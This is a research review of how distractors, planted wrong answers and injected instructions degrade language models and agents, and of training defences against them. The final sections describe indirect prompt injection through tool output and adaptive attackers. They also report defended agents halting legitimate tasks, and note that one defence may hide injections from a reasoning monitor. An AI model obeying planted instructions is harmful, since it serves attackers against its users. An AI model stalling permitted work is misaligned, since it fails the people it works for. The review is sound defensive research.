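Fine-tuning restored the length of the reasoning. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on reasoning examples, three quarters of which began with Shakespeare or unrelated conversation. Before this training, adding 32,000 tokens of the plays shortened the model's reasoning on competition maths from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. Afterwards, the same addition shortened it only from 2,869 to 2,806. But the accuracy gap with the plays narrowed only from 3.1 points to 2.3, and the gap with 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation grew from 5.4 points to 6.3. For this model, shorter reasoning was evidently not the main cause of the errors. The test used the same kinds of added text as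 the training, so it does not show whether the longer reasoning would persist with other material.

### NoisyBench

NoisyBench, the benchmark from *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), covers a wider range of tasks. Three of its eleven datasets test answering from retrieved passages, three test reasoning (AIME25 competition maths, GPQA and BBEH-Mini puzzles), and two from TauBench test tool use, with the model acting as a customer service agent. The other three test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and consist of BBQ, a test of social bias, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on self-awareness and one on survival instinct.

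Seven models answered 2,766 questions in each of four conditions:

- The clean condition contained no distractors.
- The random-document condition added 100 unrelated documents.
- The random-chat condition added 20 unrelated conversations between users and a chatbot.
- The hard-negative condition added hard negatives. The retrieval datasets already contained some, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote most of the others.

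Most of the distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens. The researchers used a language model to check that the generated hard negatives neither contained nor changed the answer, and removed 2.7% of the questions. The table shows how far each model's average score fell from its clean level, in percent.

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.0 | 19.6 | 38.3 |
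| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.6 | 19.3 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3 | 17.9 | 34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1 | 23.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.2 | 16.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 20.4 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 80.6 |

The abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure belongs to the last model in the table, which has 8 billion parameters and was the weakest of the seven on clean input. It also depends on the type of average. The paper uses the harmonic mean, which for n scores is

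$$H=\frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

A single score near zero pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. With hard negatives, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on TauBench's retail tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Without this dataset, the harmonic mean falls by 51% instead of the headline 81%. The ordinary average of all eleven scores falls by 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the ordinary average falls by about 7.5%, 16% and 29% in the three conditions.

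The scoring rules add to TauBench's influence. On most datasets, a question counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, but on TauBench every attempt has to succeed. A loss of reliability that barely changes the other scores can therefore greatly reduce the TauBench score. For example, a model that is right half the time would score 99.6% under the first rule with eight attempts, and 6% under the second with four.

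The effect also varied widely between tasks, which averages don't show. Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME25, but from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, where answers combine several retrieved passages. Some failures may have little to do with reasoning. With random documents, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.4% on GPQA, less than it would get by guessing, so many of its responses probably did not contain a usable answer.

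The paper argues that even random text can make models misaligned, but its results table shows that its main evidence comes from hard negatives. With these, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on BBQ fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. Random documents lowered Gemini's score only to 90.0% and DeepSeek's to 87.0%, and random chats lowered them to 84.0% and 85.0%. The results on survival-instinct questions support the argument better. Random chats lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4% to 53.7%, and random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7% to 49.5%. However, DeepSeek-R1 still scored 100% with random documents.

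Random text sometimes made models more likely to refuse jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safety training. Adding random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%. Refusals of harmless questions stayed about the same or fell, so the added text did not make models refuse more of everything. The researchers suggest that distractors make the signs of a jailbreak easier to detect. Another possibility is that the unrelated text disrupts wording that someone tuned to work without it.

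When the researchers mixed several types of distractor without changing the total length, scores fell further than with any single type, so content mattered as well as length. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher, but the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were about equally robust.

### Agents and longer reasoning

In another test, the researchers turned the models into agents that could use tools such as a search program and a calculator. The agents did better than the same models without tools on clean input, but worse with any of the three types of distractor. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool output, carry early mistakes into later steps, and run further searches that bring in more irrelevant text. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

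*Lost in the Noise* links longer reasoning to worse results, based on a test that sorted five answers to each question by length. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on all the datasets tested. On clean input, they were more accurate on some datasets and less accurate on others.

Question difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern when the answers compared are to the same question. But the comparison does not show that more reasoning causes errors, because a confused model may both write more and fail more often. The added-sentence experiment in *Reasoning Shift* is better evidence about cause, and there more reasoning slightly raised accuracy.

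The two papers also used different kinds of irrelevant text. Shakespeare's plays are easy to recognise as irrelevant, and models wrote less after them. In NoisyBench, models wrote more and were less accurate as the distractors became more similar to the question. Qwen 3 8B also wrote more when the Bangla maths problems contained distractors. Models probably use some of their reasoning on text that might be useful instead of on the problem.

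### Training with NoisyInstruct and RARE

The researchers built a training set, NoisyInstruct, from existing questions on maths, science, code and other subjects. Each example has a question and an answer, and may also have a distractor, a hint, or both. A language model wrote the hints, which give useful background but not the answer.

They compared four remedies:

- Prompting asks the model to find the relevant material in its context before answering.
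- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the relevant material and the correct answer.
- Outcome reward is reinforcement learning in which a second model judges only the final answer.
- The rationale-aware reward (RARE) adds a reward for the reasoning. The model has to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its output, and the judge compares this with the reference text.

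A model trained with outcome reward alone can earn the full reward even if it ignores the context and answers from memory. RARE is similar to rewards for citing the right passages in retrieval-augmented answering. The table gives the harmonic mean of Qwen3-4B's eleven scores.

| Remedy | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
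| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Outcome reward | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

For RARE with random documents, the paper reports a harmonic mean of 55.5, a gain of 55% over the untrained model. This must be an error, because a harmonic mean can't be higher than the arithmetic mean, which is 51.0 for the same eleven scores. Recalculating the harmonic mean gives the 44.6 in the table, a gain of 25%.

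Most of RARE's lead over outcome reward in that column comes from one dataset, BBEH-Mini, where RARE scored 33.4% and outcome reward 15.9%. If RARE had also scored 15.9% there, its average would have been 39.4, compared with 38.1 for outcome reward. Across all 33 combinations of dataset and distractor type, RARE did better than outcome reward in 23 and worse in 9. RARE therefore probably helps, but by less than the paper's averages suggest. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, RARE raised the averages by only 1.1 to 2.8 points over the untrained model.

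It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects greater robustness. Training with RARE raised scores on clean input too, so the models may have become better at the tasks without becoming less distractible, as happened on two of the three datasets in RAG-RL. The paper's tables do not give clean scores for the trained models. The clean scores in its first table cannot be used instead, because the two tables give different scores for the untrained model on AIME25 with random documents, 60.0% in one and 18.7% in the other.

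Supervised fine-tuning failed here, but similar training has helped in other studies. Yang and colleagues found that training on strong distractors improved a maths model, and fine-tuning on a mixture of retrieved passages worked well for question answering. Those studies trained and tested on similar questions, while the questions in NoisyInstruct differ from those in NoisyBench. The NoisyBench researchers attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys existing skills. But their learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was ten times the rate in *Reasoning Shift*, where fine-tuning did not lower clean accuracy, so a lower rate might have avoided much of the damage.

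### Instructions to robots

A robot that takes spoken or written instructions has to separate the command from anything else the user mentions. Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They ran the models in LIBERO, a simulator where a robot arm handles objects, and Habitat 2.0, a simulator where a robot also moves around a home.

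The researchers added text before or after commands such as "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". Some additions were random text, either short (3–5 words, such as "nostalgia strikes after dinner") or long (7–10 words). Others resembled the commands in the training data, for example by giving the location of a different object ("the bowl is in the basket"). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for four of the fourteen combinations of model and task set. The last column is for commands that people had reworded without changing the meaning.

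| Model and task set | Original | Short random text | Long random text | Location of another object | Reworded by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 77.5 | 43.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 | 58.2 |
| π0, LIBERO-Goal | 91.5 | 77.9 | 44.8 | 55.6 | 78.5 |
| MoDE, LIBERO-Long | 95.5 | 91.8 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| LLARP, Habitat 2.0 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 60.7 | 46.2 | 83.7 |

The abstract reports that performance can fall by less than 10% with random text and by around 50% with similar text of the same length. LLARP matches this pattern, but most of the others do not. Short random text lowered the success rate by less than 10% in only four of the fourteen combinations. Long random text did more harm than the location of another object in eleven of them, so a few extra words could matter more than similarity.

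The rewording results suggest that unfamiliar phrasing causes part of the performance loss. OpenVLA lost 19 points on LIBERO-Goal when the command was reworded but contained no distraction. LLARP was trained on more varied commands, which may be why short random text affected it less.

In some failures, the robot acted on the added text. When the prompt mentioned an apple on the sofa, LLARP went to the sofa to look for a lid, did not find it, and began picking up unrelated objects. When told to turn on the stove, π0 picked up a cup, which it did not do without the extra text. Moskalenko and colleagues also used a language model to remove irrelevant text before the robot received the command, but this worked mainly for random text.

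One of their categories consists of commands that the robot cannot carry out, such as "bite into the soft plum". This command is irrelevant to placing a wine bottle, but it is still a request, so the right response is less obvious than with a remark about the weather. A statement of another object's location is a clearer test because it contains no request.

### Questions about images

Irrelevant text can also change how a model interprets an image. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether an object was present. They then added an unrelated Wikipedia passage, either without comment or with a sentence describing it as a caption possibly related to the image.

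The passage added without comment changed accuracy by less than 2 points in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 10.6 points, for Qwen2-VL-2B. The misleading introduction lowered accuracy much more in some models. On MME, a broad test of image understanding, it lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 87.6% to 60.1%, whereas the passage without comment had raised it by 0.2 points. The model changed its answer to 42% of the questions, almost always from "yes" to "no".

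The introduction gives the passage a possible connection to the image, so some change in the answers may be reasonable. A caption that might describe the image but does not mention a dog is weak evidence against a dog. A fall of 27.5 points is still far too large, since the model could check the image itself.

Wang and colleagues found a simple pattern in the models' probabilities. They define the margin m as

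$$m=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

and fit a straight line to the margins with and without the added passage:

$$m_{\text{attacked}}\approx a\,m_{\text{clean}}+b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05 when the passage came without comment. The passage roughly halved the model's margin and shifted it towards "no". For example, an original probability of 80% for "yes" is a margin of 1.39, which the formula reduces to −0.29, or a probability of 43%, so the answer changes to "no". The answer stays "yes" if the original probability was above about 87%. Only 2.3% of the model's answers on POPE changed, because most were not close to the boundary.

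They explain the line with the softmax step in attention. If the image and question keep a share λ of the attention, then

$$m_{\text{attacked}}\approx\lambda\,m_{\text{clean}}+(1-\lambda)\,m_{\text{passage}}$$

where $m_{\text{passage}}$ represents the passage's own pull towards "yes" or "no". This treats a network with many layers and attention heads as if it had one, so it is only a rough account. The line nevertheless fits well, explaining 74–90% of the variance for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B across the four benchmarks. It also suggests a correction. The original boundary between "yes" and "no" moves from 0 to b, so a developer could answer "yes" whenever the new margin is above b. To estimate b, however, the developer needs examples with and without irrelevant text, and the value varies with the model and the kind of text.

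## Histories containing wrong answers or planted instructions

The history in a prompt may include the model's earlier mistakes, a user's wrong guess, or a command hidden in a web page by a stranger. None of these is strictly irrelevant, because each is a claim about the answer or an instruction to the model. A model can ignore an unrelated remark without loss, but it needs some reason to reject a proposed answer. Distractors that an attacker finds by search are a borderline case.

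### Distractors found by search

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, later published as *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), distractors found by search lowered average accuracy by 52 points, about 7.5 times as much as distractors written in a single attempt. The comparison did not include random text. Lengthening the questions without changing their meaning lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

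A language model writes additions to the question that are intended to make a wrong option more attractive, and the search favours those that lower the target model's success rate. An automatic check discards additions that change the question's meaning. The remaining text may contain no statement about the answer, but its selection depended on which options were wrong, so an ideal predictor that knew about the selection could use the text as a clue.

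Some of the harm also comes from the choice of questions. The search made four models fail on 53–59% of questions without filtering, and on 72–79% when a classifier first selected questions that looked vulnerable.

About 82% of questions were vulnerable in both of the two models compared or resistant in both. Distractors found by search therefore probably work because of something the models share, such as a tendency to choose plausible wrong options.

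Telling the models to focus on the essential part of the question changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO) helped much more. DPO trains a model to prefer one response over another for the same prompt, in this case the correct answer over a wrong one. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on distracted questions rose from 19.5% to 68.0%, and two other small models gained 17.5 and 22.8 points. These scores do not show whether the training also changed accuracy on clean questions.

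### Earlier mistakes in the history

A wrong answer in the history is conflicting context. If the answer comes from a source that is usually right, even an ideal predictor should give it some weight until the predictor has worked out the problem. Five copies of the same answer should get little more weight than one.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models complete but wrong solutions to maths, science, coding and puzzle problems, and asked the models to check each solution before solving the problem themselves. They report that performance typically fell by 10–20% across eight tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four sets of competition maths problems.

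| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 57.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7 | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 lost only about 3 points, which may be due to chance because the four sets contain just 60 problems. The loss for gpt-oss-20b is far too large to be due to chance. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy fell over successive rounds, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

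In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers either as a user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier replies. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested the wrong answer and 37% when it appeared in the assistant's earlier replies. On coding problems, the drops were 45% and 36%. In three small open models tested on multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five.

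Correct answers in the history can also narrow what a model produces. For one coding problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 different programs in 50 attempts. When the history contained five replies with the same correct program, it wrote only one distinct program in 50 attempts.

### Separating copying from difficulty

Models write more wrong drafts on hard problems, so simply comparing conversations with and without mistakes would confuse the effect of mistakes with the effect of difficulty. Both papers avoid this by testing the same problems with and without the planted material. Cheng and colleagues also kept only problems for which three strong open models had together produced at least two right and two wrong solutions. This ensured that every problem was solvable and that the drafts were realistic attempts by capable models. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the longer prompt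 cannot explain the losses.

To test for copying more directly, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. The tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. For example, the distance between (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) + 4 is 1 because they differ in one operation. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions to the same problem written without it. The models reused parts of the failed calculation even when they did not repeat its answer.

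Nam and colleagues ran a simpler check on GPQA, where each question has three wrong options, by planting one of those options at random. If the planted answer only made the question harder, about a third of the models' wrong answers would match it. In seven open models, the matching share was 45–87% after two earlier mistakes and 75–99% after ten. A single suggestion from the user had a less consistent effect, with a share of 89% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 35% in Gemma 2 2B, close to chance.

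A model's initial success rate on a question also correlated only weakly with its success after planted errors, so models could fail even on questions they had reliably solved.

A wrong draft can lower accuracy even when it has been identified as wrong. When Cheng and colleagues stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong, accuracy stayed well below the clean level on most tasks. In cases where the model itself had judged the draft incorrect, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy, but gpt-oss-20b still did badly.

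gpt-oss-20b did worse when it was asked to check a wrong draft. On one set of competition problems, it scored 58.6% with no draft, 42.3% with a wrong draft, and 20.5% with a wrong draft and a request to check it. The request helped Nemotron-32B on GPQA, raising its score with a wrong draft from 39.4% to 49.4%.

Another remedy is to clean up the draft before using it. Cheng and colleagues had each model plan a strategy without the draft, then keep only the draft's steps that seemed correct and useful. This raised gpt-oss-20b's GPQA score from 26.7% to 43.7%, close to its clean score of 47.0%, but at least doubled the computation required.

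They also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The examples trained it to check the draft, then reuse a correct answer or start again after finding an error. Accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of only ten competition problems. On the other three sets, the model regained 2 to 7 of the 27 to 37 percentage points it had lost. It also became worse at using correct drafts.

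### Reinforcement learning with synthetic errors

Nam and colleagues instead planted errors during reinforcement learning. They trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on existing multiple-choice questions, adding wrong answers to the prompts and rewarding only a correct final answer. One version of each model was trained on about 3,400 science questions and another on about 2,700 social reasoning questions. They compared these with models trained the same way without planted errors. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the training benchmark and two similar ones.

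| Model and type of question | Three earlier mistakes: ordinary training | Three earlier mistakes: trained with errors | User's wrong answer: ordinary training | User's wrong answer: trained with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, science and general knowledge | 39.5 | 42.8 | 12.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, social | 46.3 | 62.7 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, science and general knowledge | 28.8 | 46.4 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
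| Gemma 2 2B, social | 24.8 | 62.8 | 22.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, science and general knowledge | 58.6 | 58.4 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, social | 47.3 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 61.0 |

Averaged over the six rows of the paper's table, training with errors raised accuracy from 40.9% to 56.4% after earlier mistakes and from 32.6% to 52.2% when the user gave a wrong answer. The paper reports relative gains of 43% and 60%, but the first is 38% by the table's figures. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on science and general knowledge.

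Ordinary reinforcement learning could make a model more vulnerable. It lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the science questions from 71.6% to 14.4% when the prompt contained a user's wrong answer, whereas training with errors raised it to 91.5%.

All of these scores come from prompts with planted errors, so they do not show how much the gap between scores on clean and attacked prompts narrowed. If the planted answer is always wrong, a model can also learn to avoid it without learning to judge it. Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% on GPQA after this training, about what it would get by ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three. A test with correct answers planted in the same positions would show whether the models had learned this shortcut.

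The training also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes in live conversations. Errors can be planted alongside problems that a model can solve, but its own mistakes are often on problems it cannot solve even if it ignores the failed attempt.

### Guided adversarial self-play

Small regression models learned to discount false examples only after training on them, and fixed errors may stop being useful once a model has learned to resist them. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, have the model produce new errors as it improves. Their method, GASP, gives the same model two roles, a polluter that corrupts solutions and an agent that has to recover:

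1. Sample 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and keep those that the initial model solves in four out of four attempts.
2. Take a correct solution and cut it off at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
3. Have the polluter replace roughly the next tenth of the solution with a plausible but misleading passage.
4. Have the agent continue from there. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the polluter receives the opposite.
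5. Update the model in both roles and repeat.

The initial model reliably solved every problem, so a failure is probably due to the corruption. The method needs only the final answers, whereas RARE also compares the model's reasoning with a reference text.

At first, the agent almost never recovers, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If the agent recovers 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of cases, and the model learns nothing because no attempt is better than the others.

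Li and colleagues therefore add repair guidance. They show the model both the correct and the corrupted passage, have it write a short repair, and then train it to produce that repair when its prompt contains only the corrupted passage. Repairs written by GPT-5 worked less well. The model assigned them a lower probability than its own repairs, which the researchers argue makes each training step less effective.

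The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The corrupted columns cover only problems the model had solved in all four attempts, so these scores can be higher than the clean ones. GPT-5 wrote the corrupted passages for these tests.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, GASP | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, self-play without repairs | Corrupted, GASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
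| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 34.4 | 95.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9 | 72.4 | 14.3 | 36.7 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 82.9 | 13.8 | 40.5 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 93.7 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 98.7 |

GASP removed almost all the damage from this kind of corruption, and clean accuracy rose as well. But the test places errors the same way as the training, and often leaves much of a correct solution before the error. A complete wrong draft, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, could be harder to overcome. GASP helped much less with the models' own mistakes. After training, the models corrected 6–11% of the problems they had failed, up from 0–4%.

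*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game with misleading hints. The adversary's reward on each problem is the model's success rate without the hint minus its success rate with it. If the model solves a problem in 80% of attempts without the hint and 30% with it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is at most 0.1 on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time without the hint, so the adversary gains little from problems that are too hard for the model. The model also continues to train on problems without hints. Average scores on seven maths benchmarks rose by 7.2 to 10.2 points in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Hints written by the smallest model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by 4–5 points.

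### Instructions planted in tool output

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in material that an agent will retrieve, such as an email or web page. The command may have nothing to do with the user's task. But the agent can't ignore every instruction in retrieved material, because the task may depend on following some of them. For example, a website may legitimately require the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox.

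Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, use three measures:

- Utility is the share of clean tasks that the agent completes.
- Utility under attack is the share of tasks that it completes when the tool output contains an injection.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

The last two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can do what both the user and the attacker want, or neither. An agent that stopped using its tools would have an attack success rate near zero but would be useless. The table shows results in percent for Gemma-4-12B on two tests of tool use, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. PromptGuard 2 is a filter that tries to detect injections. SecAlign++ trains the model with DPO to prefer responses to the user over responses to the injection.

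| Defence | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: utility | AgentDyn: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |

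PromptGuard 2 more than halved the attack success rate on AgentDojo, but in at least 41% of attacked runs the agent achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. SecAlign++ nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDyn but lowered utility by 16 points even without an attack. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to resist such attacks sometimes stop halfway through a legitimate task. In one example, the model asked the user for a verification code that it could have retrieved with its tools.

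### Training a model to match its own clean behaviour

Clean-context distillation trains a model to match the original model's behaviour on clean input, whether or not the prompt contains an injection. It needs a clean version of each prompt only during training, when developers have one because they added the injection themselves, whereas clean-state patching needed one every time the model ran.

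In RAISED, the original model first invents small tool-use tasks, solves them and writes injections for the tool output. Many of the tasks require following legitimate guidance from a tool, so a model that ignores all such guidance would do badly. A copy of the model then trains to minimise

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the copy in training, and $h_i$ is the clean history before token i of the original solution. $h_i'$ is either $h_i$ itself or $h_i$ with injections added. Examples without injections keep the model's ordinary behaviour from changing, and those with injections train it to act as if the injections were absent.

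Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, let the model in training write its own response to the attacked input. The original model, given the clean input, then scores each token $z_t$ of that response:

$$A_t=\log p_0(z_t\mid \text{clean input},z_{<t})-\log p_\theta(z_t\mid \text{attacked input},z_{<t})$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the model in training gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the token is part of the user's task and the original model gives it 0.6, its score is +0.18. If the token is part of obeying the injection and the original model gives it 0.001, its score is −6.2. A response that answers the user and then obeys the attacker therefore gets different feedback on its two parts. A single reward for the whole response could not do this.

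Peng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on SEP, which hides an injection in text the model has to process, and on AgentDojo. They used six fixed attacks and an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacker was a language model trained separately against each defended model and given ten tries per example. The table gives percentages, and its third row shows ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward for each response.

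| Training | SEP: fixed attacks succeed | SEP: adaptive attacks succeed | AgentDojo: attacks succeed | AgentDojo: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 97.9 | 26.7 | 92.8 |
| SecAlign++ | 28.9 | 94.0 | 5.5 | 92.8 |
| One reward per response | 15.0 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 82.5 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 90.7 |

SecAlign++ looked fairly robust to fixed attacks but gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED only on attacks that weren't tailored to the defended model, so the attack success rates of 1–2% may not hold against a determined attacker. SecOPD outperforms SecAlign++ by a large margin on SEP but by only 0.8 points on AgentDojo, a difference that could be due to chance.

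SecOPD averaged 88.1% on seven tests without attacks, the same as the undefended model, but individual answers changed. The researchers examined 46 maths problems that were marked correct for the undefended model and wrong for the SecOPD model. The SecOPD model got the mathematics wrong in only four. In 20 it switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in 10 it stopped too early. The scoring program had wrongly rejected the other 12 answers.

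SecOPD also requires the developer to mark which parts of the prompt are trusted, which is not always possible. Because the model learns to reason as if there were no injection, its reasoning may not mention one. This could make it harder for a monitor that reads the reasoning to detect attacks.

The way an injection is presented also affects whether a defence works. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to resist attacks that arrived as follow-up messages during maths problems. These attacks made the model fail 18% of the problems it had solved before the injection, but the same text made it fail 53% when presented as a retrieved document.

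One training method varies how the injected evidence is presented and rewards the model for answering correctly after an attack. When the evidence is false, the method also trains the model to preserve key steps of the reasoning it produces without an attack. Training only on attacks presented as retrieved documents lowered their success rate from 65.5% to 6.1%. Training on attacks presented as documents and as tool output gave an average attack success rate of 13.9% across four presentations, including two not used in training.
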